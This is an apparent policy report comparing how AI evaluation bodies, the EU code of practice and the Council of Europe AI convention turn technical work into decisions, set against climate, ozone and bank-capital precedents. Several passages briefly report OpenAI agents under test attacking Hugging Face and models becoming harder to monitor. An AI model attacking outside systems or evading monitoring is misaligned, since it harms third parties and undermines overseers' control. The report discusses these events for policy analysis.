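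Even willing officials may receive an inaccurate account of the test results. In the full report on the agent tests, Model E solved fewer hacking tasks as the evaluators made its output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. The shorter official version, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models. This error is harmless because both models are anonymous, but officials mostly read summaries, and a similar error about a named model could affect a decision to restrict it.

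### What the Paris Call adds

In the version of the Paris Call that Government.nl published, the signatories recognise that the network can help make evaluation results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". This recognition from national leaders and the heads of large AI companies gives the institutes some political standing, but not a mandate.

The Call's signatories would have trouble giving the network orders, because only four of the network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) signed it. The United States, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU did not. Some signatories, such as Bahrain and Sierra Leone, are not members of the network.

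The signatories need some work that the network has not finished. The institutes have begun to discuss a report template, which could become the standard format for published findings promised in the Call. The Canadian institute has also proposed a starting point for deciding what is sensitive. It favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold test questions about weapons or hacking and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

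### Work at the ITU and in China

Other groups besides the network are also working on common tests. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, held its AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. A workshop there on 8 July built on the benchmarking work of the ITU's Study Group 21. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used the same summit to launch the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, a project for pooling benchmarks and testing capacity. It invites organisations worldwide to take part.

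These efforts serve different political audiences. The network's members are mostly wealthy democracies and do not include China. Nearly every government belongs to the ITU, including many with no testing institute. The Chinese initiative is open to organisations anywhere, but a Chinese government academy started it, so American companies may be reluctant to share test data or model access.

Some overlap in testing is useful. Singapore's mistake was found only because two other teams had run the same test, and the teams could correct it only because they shared their code and logs. If a body in Beijing and one in London published scores of 90 and 96 for the same model but kept their logs private, nobody outside could tell whether the model had behaved differently or one team's software had misread the answers. Each government would probably trust its own institute.

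Competing testing methods let developers quote whichever score suits them. A government without its own experts might choose a method because of its trade or diplomatic ties. The few people able to write good tests would spend time writing similar ones for different organisations.

Komaitis proposes connecting the different groups so that an evaluation in London can be compared with one in Nairobi, and a benchmark from Singapore can be reproduced elsewhere. Komaitis uses internet security as the model. After a worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams, and since 1990 a forum called FIRST has helped them exchange information without putting any one team in charge. For AI, Komaitis says, evaluators would also need common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models.

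The easiest connection would be a shared record of how each group ran a test, covering the model version, prompts, settings and scoring rules. Rival organisations could agree on this while still disagreeing about which dangers to test for. The institutes' testing software could help. The pilot used Inspect and Moonshot, and the prompts from the language exercise are public on Moonshot, so a group in China could rerun those tests without joining the network.

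### The case for distance from politics

The network has survived a change of government in its most powerful member, the United States. In November 2024, Hersey asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper cooperation. The United States still attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian government, and in 2026 it published the San Diego conclusions itself, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The new US government did not sign the Paris Call, but it probably finds it easier to stay in a network that only discusses measurement.

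The United States, though a member, has taken part in only some of the joint testing. It helped lead the pilot but is not among the participants in the language or agent exercises, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had adapted.

Distance from politics also makes it easier for the institutes to admit mistakes. Singapore's institute let the network publish its wrong score beside the corrected one. A ministry that had already restricted a model because of the first score might have defended that score instead. The reports on the later exercises also avoid embarrassing companies by not revealing which model got which result.

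Countries can share testing methods without sharing laws. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, points out that countries with quite different approaches to regulating AI agree that today's evaluations are inadequate. Even if evaluations improve, some countries may make them compulsory and others may leave them voluntary. An institute can therefore help write a test without committing its government to use it.

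### The case that the network lacks authority

Anonymous results protect cooperation, but a government cannot use them to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The network cannot require developers to provide models, and its published exercises relied mostly on models that anyone can download. Institutes arrange access to unreleased models separately. CAISI, for example, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The institutes with the best access therefore learn things that others, such as Kenya's, may never learn.

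The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a method can ignore it. The Paris Call does not change this, because it has no penalties either.

The lack of a political body requesting these methods may also affect which ones the institutes write first. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The network has not publicly answered those questions about its own work. It started with the tests that new evaluators are most likely to run, which is reasonable for training them, but governments are still waiting for methods to assess the most dangerous abilities. A deadline might have changed the order of the work, though it would not have solved the scientific problems with testing agents.

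The network needs someone to act on its results, as critics say, but politicians don't have to control the tests for that to happen. The four members that signed the Paris Call could ask for a report template by a fixed date and promise to adopt it or explain publicly why not. They would not need all ten members to agree, because three institutes ran the pilot and three ran the hacking tests. American experts could help with the drafting, as they did in 2024, without their government signing the Call.

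## Drafting under a legal mandate in the EU and the Council of Europe

The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) worked under a legal mandate, whereas the government testing institutes choose their own work. The AI Act, an EU law in force since August 2024, required the code, set a deadline for it and made public authorities responsible for assessing it. The drafters finished ten weeks late, but the legal duties that the code explains still began on time. Technical standards for another part of the law were more than a year late, and legislators postponed the duties that relied on them.

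The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put general duties into a treaty and then wrote a method for assessing AI risks.

### What the AI Act ordered

Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The code was meant to explain how companies could meet both sets of duties.

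*Article 56*, an online edition of the provision behind the code, gives 2 May 2025 as the deadline. If the code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the European Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. This gave companies a reason to cooperate, because they would probably have had less influence over rules the Commission wrote alone. By contrast, when ministers missed their Seoul target for shared thresholds, nobody else had the power to set them.

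The law also requires the AI Office and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, to assess whether the code covers both articles and to publish their assessment, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must then keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims.

### Thirteen drafters and about a thousand participants

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited people to take part, and nearly 1,000 joined the online kick-off two months later, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a progress page from March 2025. They included model developers, companies that build on those models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. They formed a plenary with four working groups. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. There were 13, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose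 AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Everyone else could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Plenary opens |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers only |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with working group meetings from 18 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with meetings in January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with written comments due by 30 March |
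| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 2 August 2025 | Companies' duties begin |

Published participant counts differ. The Commission gave "nearly 1000" at the start and "over 1,000" at the end, while Gustavo Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) gives more than 1,400. People may have joined along the way, but none of these figures shows how many contributed to the text. The first working group meeting took place four days after the first draft, so few organisations without full-time policy staff could have prepared detailed comments.

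The experts produced the first draft 45 days after the kick-off and the second five weeks later. The longest gap, four months, came between the third draft and the final code. The chairs had already written in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation.

The delay left companies 23 days to study the final code before their duties began. To compensate, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith, which Gasiola describes as an informal one-year grace period. The law's start date stayed the same partly because the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, it has to wait until August 2027.

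### How the chapters changed what companies could refuse

The final code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Verfassungsblog, this division dates from the third draft, in which the experts separated duties that apply to every provider from those that apply only to providers of the most advanced models.

The division follows the law, but it also gave companies a way to accept only part of the code. When the final text was published, it was unclear whether the Commission would allow this. According to Gasiola, requiring companies to adopt the whole code would avoid fragmentation, but it would be hard to reconcile with a voluntary text and might deter some companies.

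On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's*, 2025). According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". The Commission accepted the partial signature, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements. If the experts had kept the code as a single text, xAI would have had to sign all of it or none, and might well have refused the safety measures too.

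### Risk limits under the code

The safety and security chapter is far more detailed than any of the summit texts. It has a default list of systemic risks that every provider of an advanced model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offences, and harmful manipulation. Providers must monitor their models before and after release, report serious incidents, and allow external evaluators to examine them, a provision Gasiola calls controversial.

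Seven of the nine companies that signed the Paris Call had already signed the EU code. The Call's promise on independent evaluation is limited by "existing practices and arrangements", which for those of the seven with the most advanced models include the code's fairly demanding rules. This qualification therefore weakens the promise less than it first seems to.

Although the EU had a legal mandate, a deadline and 13 appointed drafters, its code lets each provider make the central choice of how much risk to accept, and sets no shared limits. The provider chooses acceptance criteria in advance, compares each risk with them, and adds safeguards until the risk meets them. The companies that published safety frameworks after Seoul also set their own thresholds.

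This weakens the idea that governments lack common thresholds mainly because they have not asked anyone to write them. A mandate can make people produce a text, but the drafters may still leave out whatever they cannot agree on or do not feel entitled to decide. Nobody had elected the independent experts, so they had good reason to hesitate over how much danger Europeans should accept.

The same discretion makes the results hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the British research organisation GovAI, found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they test whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. It also found that evaluations have focused on ordinary public release and have covered programmes that give selected users special access less consistently. The AI Office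 can still order a company to reduce a risk, which no summit can do. If it does so often enough, it may end up setting limits case by case.

### The assessment and the signatures

The Commission confirmed the code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. It found that the code met the test in Article 56 and said the AI Board would issue its own assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Board also found the code adequate.

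A refusal was always unlikely because the AI Office had appointed the chairs and organised the meetings, so it was judging a process it had run itself. Rejecting the code at that stage would also have left companies with duties but no guidance while the Commission wrote replacement rules. The Board was more independent, although its members had followed the drafting through regular briefings. The duty to publish an assessment still had some value because it put both bodies on record as responsible for the text.

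Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement for these companies will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

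Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since shrunk to 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list does not explain why the number fell. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Amazon did not sign the Paris Call, so the prospect of easier dealings with a regulator seems to have attracted companies that a political appeal did not. Meta has signed neither text, and no Chinese companies were among the code's early signatories.

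### Complaints from both sides

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that civil society groups and safety advocates complained during the drafting that the experts deferred too much to technology companies, while industry groups found the drafts too restrictive. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken the Act.

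The timetable supports the complaint that model developers had privileged access. In each drafting round, the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to their places in the plenary. The first workshop took place three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission names that workshop and a public consultation as the draft's two sources in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Other groups could answer the consultation, but developers could also discuss their answers with the chairs, who were writing the text. With the third draft, the chairs announced plans to invite civil society organisations too, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

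The Commission justified the workshops by calling developers the code's "main addressees", and wrote that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the discussions. As with the G7's reporting form, developers' role as addressees is a good reason to consult them, but it does not justify consulting them first and more often. It is much harder to establish what the workshops changed. Meta was eligible to attend and still rejected the code, so not every developer with access got the text it wanted.

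ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who objected to "legal uncertainties" in the EU code of practice and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. EU sources replied that signing was voluntary, and that companies that declined would have to show compliance in other ways.

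The EU's reply is correct in strict legal terms, since Meta owes only what the law requires. But the Commission suggests that companies outside the code measure themselves against it, and GovAI notes that the code informs how the Commission judges their alternatives. Meta can therefore refuse to sign the code more easily than it can avoid the code's content. The objection would be strongest where the code goes beyond what the law clearly requires.

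### How the Commission uses the code in 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed risk assessments and safeguards with providers. Its formal powers, which began on 2 August 2026, include demanding information, obtaining access to a model for testing, ordering safeguards, withdrawing a model from the market and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office will still use the dialogues first and turn to these powers where the dialogues are not enough.

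The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show what the Office now expects. He says companies should by now have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". Under that wording, the code is the standard for everyone, which is close to what Meta had feared.

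The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether it can be enforced over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. OpenAI had signed the code, which requires it to monitor its most advanced models before release as well. The voluntary code may therefore cover conduct that the Act might not. This is useful for safety, but it also lends some support to Meta's complaint about scope.

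Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post rather than through its own channels, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. By November the Commission was more active. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

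Staffing limits how far officials can check the answers. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff and can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In November, three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

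Drafting has also continued. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published in October 2026, interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. It also gives companies a detailed checklist for assigning these jobs. Readers still needed a legal analysis of a few paragraphs 15 months after the code was published, which shows how much a finished technical text can leave open. The AI Office must also review the whole code at least every two years, and signatories will have to decide whether to sign each new version.

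### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI inside a medical device. The law sets general requirements, including accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write those standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

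The Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. The standards bodies approved their first one only in the summer of 2026, about when the rules for most high-risk systems were due to start. A company preparing for that original start date would have had to design its controls without knowing what the standards would contain, and perhaps rebuild them later.

Legislators amended the law first. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that duties for certain high-risk systems now begin in December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028, a delay of a year.

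The late standards were a major cause of the delay. When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. It would hardly have set this condition if the standards had been ready.

They were not the only cause. The European Commission justified the proposal more broadly, citing "implementation challenges" that had emerged in consultations throughout 2025. Governments were also late in naming a single contact point for market supervision. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but only eight member states had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao. Companies were already pressing for a two-year pause in July 2025, when much of the public argument was about Europe's competitiveness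 rather than the progress of standards committees.

Comparing the standards with the code helps to separate these causes. Companies also wanted relief from the duties the code explained, yet those duties began on schedule, so political pressure alone was evidently not enough to move that date. The code was ten weeks late but arrived before the duties began, whereas the standards missed their deadline by more than a year. The number of companies probably mattered too, because a few dozen model providers can discuss unclear points with the AI Office directly, but thousands of firms that make or use high-risk systems cannot. On this evidence, the late standards made some postponement very hard to avoid, and the wider campaign for lighter rules made it easier to agree on a long one.

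The Commission could in principle have filled the gap itself, because the Act lets it write common specifications when standards are late or inadequate. Such a fallback puts pressure on drafters only if they believe officials have the time and expertise to use it. That was plausible for a code on a handful of companies' models, but less so for standards on subjects ranging from data quality to cybersecurity across many industries.

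Fixed dates remove an incentive for delay that the Commission's original idea would have created. Under that idea, the duties would have begun only when the standards were finished or a final cut-off arrived. Many members of standards committees come from companies that will have to follow the law, so each month of disagreement before the cut-off would have given those companies another month without regulation. That incentive is a problem even if nobody delays deliberately. The drawback of a fixed date is that legislators may have to choose again in 2027 between enforcing vague requirements and postponing them a second time.

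### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe separated the political and technical texts more sharply than the EU did. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses in those areas, but they can choose the method.

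The negotiating committee supplied a possible method that November, six months after the Council adopted the treaty. HUDERIA is a four-part methodology for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor first studies the system and the setting in which people will use it, to decide how serious the risks might be. The assessor then consults the people the system may affect, judges how severe and likely each harm is, and draws up a plan to prevent or remedy them.

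The convention legally requires governments that join it to manage risks, but they may use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method. Two governments could therefore comply and still assess the same policing software in quite different ways. As with the EU code, the people affected depend on how carefully others work out the details.

### Who could be in the drafting room

Drafting the treaty led to a dispute over who could take part. Civil society organisations had been observers in the committee, but in January 2023 the detailed drafting moved to a group open only to governments that might join the treaty. The United States reportedly asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still comment in the full committee, usually after governments had worked out the wording.

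Governments had a reasonable case for some privacy, because they must ratify the treaty and officials compromise more easily when their offers won't be published the next day. But a human rights treaty mainly protects people from governments and companies, and the organisations that speak for those people could no longer observe the stage at which exceptions enter the text. In Brussels, civil society groups could at least read each draft of the code and comment on it in writing. Developers, who would have to follow the code, had more time with its drafters, just as the governments that would be bound by the treaty were most closely involved in writing it.

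### The treaty's status

Countries have signed the treaty slowly but steadily. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Armenia's signature on 27 January 2026 brought the total to 19 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed on 15 June 2026. A signature shows that a government intends to join, but the treaty binds it only after ratification and entry into force.

The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on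 Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists no date of entry into force for the EU, which suggests that too few others had ratified by the middle of 2026.

Within the EU, another assessment form may become more widely used than HUDERIA. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they put it into service. The AI Office has drafted a template for this with the EU's human rights agency and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk. Once the template is final, those organisations must use it and send the results to a national authority. A city council that wants AI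 to help decide who receives benefits will therefore have to complete the template, whether or not it also uses HUDERIA.

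## How climate, ozone and finance bodies turn technical work into decisions

Long before the EU wrote a code of practice for AI, governments were turning technical work into international decisions in different ways. On climate change, they negotiate every line of a scientific summary but do not have to act on it. On the ozone layer, a treaty requires them to review their limits on harmful chemicals at least every four years and lets them tighten those limits without a new ratification. In banking, the leaders of large economies promised to put an expert committee's rules into national law, and reviewers publish grades on how closely each country has followed them.

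### Line-by-line approval of climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is made up of governments, but scientists write its reports by assessing published research. A typical report has long technical chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, experts review the first draft of the chapters, and experts and governments then review the second for at least eight weeks. Governments also send written comments on the final draft of the summary before their delegates meet to review it line by line.

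The scientists attend that meeting. A delegate can ask for a clearer or milder sentence, and the authors can object if the chapters do not support it. Even after governments have accepted the full report, the authors may edit it to match the summary, as long as they list the changes in writing.

The IPCC (2024) describes three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary line by line, "adopt" the longer part of a synthesis report section by section, and "accept" the chapters as a whole without debating the wording. "Adopt" is the middle level here, though it is usually the strongest verb available at a summit. Even specialists mix the terms up. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) describes governments adopting a summary and approving the underlying report, although the official terms are "approve" and "accept" respectively.

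Governments have several chances to shape a report before they approve it line by line. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the procedure, traces their influence back to when they elect the panel's leadership, approve the outline and nominate authors. It notes that delegates often receive the final draft of the summary a day, or even an hour, before the meeting opens.

### The report on 1.5°C

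When governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in December 2015, they invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. The IPCC says it accepted the invitation in Nairobi in April 2016. It later agreed an outline that cited the paragraph containing the request (IPCC decision XLIV-4). In October 2018, delegates from more than 130 countries met in Incheon, South Korea, and took six days and the whole of the last night to approve the report's summary.

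Governments requested the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, set its due date and approved every sentence of its summary. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, they could not agree on how to acknowledge the report.

The dispute arose in the conference's scientific advisory body, whose draft conclusions "noted" the report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that the Maldives, speaking for small island states, asked for "welcoming" instead. The EU, Canada, Norway, South Africa, Argentina and the group of least developed countries were among the supporters. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia objected. Delegates considered a compromise that would welcome the experts' efforts, but many rejected it because they wanted to welcome the report itself. The body then used a procedural rule to move the question to its next session.

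The United States was willing to accept "noted". A State Department spokesman, quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*, said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement". In a statement reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), the American delegation added that accepting the report and approving its summary in October had not implied endorsement either. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's description of approval and acceptance as forms of endorsement. Under the American reading, approval means agreeing that the summary fairly reflects the chapters, so a government remains free to reject their conclusions.

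Saudi Arabia's negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told the news site Carbon Brief that delegates had already agreed a clean text in the negotiating room and that the island states should have objected there. That is a fair complaint about procedure. Eco-Business's *COP24 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Katowice* reports that Shasly also thought the report had scientific gaps. The conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

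Because governments had approved the summary in Incheon, none could plausibly argue in Katowice that activists or a few scientists had written it without them. But the 2015 request set a deadline for the report but not for a response, so governments could request and approve the work and still decline to say what they would do about it.

### How the ozone treaty ties assessments to decisions

The *1987 Montreal Protocol* controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires its parties, the countries that have joined it, to assess these controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts and set their terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report. Between assessments, the parties also ask a technology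 and economics panel specific questions, such as how soon an industry could do without a chemical.

The parties can then tighten the controls by a procedure called adjustment. The treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, requires the secretariat to circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting. Under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notification.

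The parties used this procedure in Copenhagen in November 1992 to bring forward the phase-out of CFCs. The year before, they had asked the expert panels to study an earlier date, suggesting 1997 as an example.

| Decision | Limit on CFCs in developed countries, as a share of 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 per cent from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent from 1995, 15 per cent from 1997, zero from 2000 |
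| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 per cent from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The zero limit allowed some exemptions, such as essential medical uses, and developing countries had longer to comply. No parliament had to ratify the Copenhagen adjustments, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that they took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

The shortcut applies only to chemicals already on the treaty's lists, so governments had consented in advance only to stricter limits on those. In Copenhagen the parties also wanted to control new chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide. For that they needed an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

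Adjustments can also correct the measurements. The treaty gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from a kilogram of it with that from a kilogram of a standard CFC. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). This reduced a country's recorded use of methyl bromide by about 14 per cent, although farmers were using as much as before.

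Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls on a schedule, with a new expert report each time. It does not require them to tighten the controls, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for a single country to hold out against doing so.

### Bank capital after the financial crisis

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners would lose before its depositors and lenders lost anything. Many banks had too little when the 2008 financial crisis began. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, the leaders of the G20 promised international rules on the amount and quality of bank capital by the end of 2010. They described the deadlines for their financial reforms as "strict and precise timetables" (G20, 2009).

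The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions write common standards, drafted the rules. It published proposals in December 2009. In June 2010, G20 finance ministers told it to have the rules ready for the leaders' summit in Seoul that November (quoted in the G20 Research Group's *2010 Seoul G20 Final Compliance Report*, 2011).

The committee's governing body agreed on the central numbers on 12 September 2010, less than a year after the Pittsburgh summit. These set how much common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses best, a bank must hold as a share of its risk-weighted assets. According to the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the minimum would rise from 2 to 4.5 per cent, and banks would need a further buffer of 2.5 per cent, for a total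 of 7 per cent.

A bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion had needed $2 billion of common equity and would now need $7 billion. The real increase was larger, because the old 2 per cent applied before certain deductions from capital and the new 7 per cent applied after stricter ones. A bank that falls below 7 per cent, and so into the buffer, may keep operating, but the closer it gets to 4.5 per cent, the less it can pay out in dividends and bonuses.

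G20 leaders endorsed the package in Seoul in November 2010 and "committed to adopt and implement fully these standards" through national laws, from January 2013 to January 2019 (G20 Seoul Summit document). The text they endorsed was not quite finished, and the final rules came out on 16 December (Mondaq, *Basel III the nearly full picture*). The risk of endorsing it early was reduced because the numbers were already public and the supervisors who had agreed on them would be applying them at home.

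### Grading the countries

Two groups checked whether governments kept the promise and reached rather different results. In 2011 the G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, gave 14 of the 20 members full marks, including the EU, and gave only Argentina the lowest score. The test was lenient because a government could pass by opening a public consultation.

The Basel Committee's reviewers compared the actual regulations with the standard, clause by clause. In December 2014, the Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Of the 14 parts of the EU's rules, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. The two failures concerned banks that estimate credit risk with their own models, and an exemption for certain derivatives. According to *The European Union is the global laggard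 on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the United States was "largely compliant" and every other jurisdiction reviewed by then was "compliant".

The committee can't fine anyone, and its grades have not made governments act quickly. It published the last parts of the reform between 2017 and 2019 and wanted them in force by January 2023. According to Basel Committee (2026), three quarters of its member jurisdictions had published all the necessary rules by 30 September 2026, but only 47 per cent had fully put them into effect. The count excludes Russia because its entry has not been updated since September 2021. In October 2025 the committee changed the name of the grade the EU had received to "partially non-compliant", citing "greater clarity" in a note on its review of the United States.

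The table sets out the four questions for the three decisions.

| | 1.5°C report | CFC phase-out | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the technical work | Parties to the UN climate convention | The ozone treaty, and its parties in 1991 | G20 leaders |
| Who wrote it | Scientists, with governments approving the summary | Expert panels wrote the assessments; the parties set the limits | Central banks and supervisors |
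| Who had to respond | Nobody | The parties, who had to assess their controls | G20 governments, by political promise |
| By when | Report in 2018; no date for a response | At least every four years | Rules by the end of 2010; national laws from 2013 to 2019 |

### Speed

Writers on AI disagree about how closely to copy such bodies. Wheeler takes financial rule-makers as a model. Komaitis prefers a looser network, and Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues doubt that any other arrangement could keep up with AI.

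The critics are right that the climate timetable would be too slow for AI. The 1.5°C report took 34 months from request to approval. If governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 had ordered a report on the same schedule, they would have approved it in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the 34 months went on choosing authors, drafting and review, while the approval meeting in Incheon took only six days. The UN's AI panel gives governments no vote on its text, but it saved time mainly by completing the other stages faster.

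The ozone procedure is a better guide because governments negotiated and ratified the treaty once and can now change a limit in about a year, counting six months' notice and six months before the change takes effect. A year is too long for revising an AI test, since developers may release several models in that time, but it might be about right for a risk limit. The level of danger people will accept from a model that helps with biological weapons should not change with every release, and companies need some warning before a limit changes. An AI agreement could let testing institutes revise their methods whenever they need to and require governments to review the limits every year.

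The restriction to listed substances would matter more for AI than it did for ozone. Chemists rarely discover that a product already in wide use destroys ozone, whereas a new model can turn out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had listed. Governments would have to either define the list broadly, in terms of harms such as mass casualties, or accept that the newest dangers would always need the slower procedure.

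### Producers and rivals

Frontier AI, like CFCs, comes from a small number of companies, which makes oversight easier. Officials could count CFCs at the factory and at the border, and the ozone treaty requires each country to report its production, imports and exports. Governments could ask for similar reports on the computing power used to train frontier models. Counting the models afterwards would be much harder, because anyone can copy a downloadable model at almost no cost.

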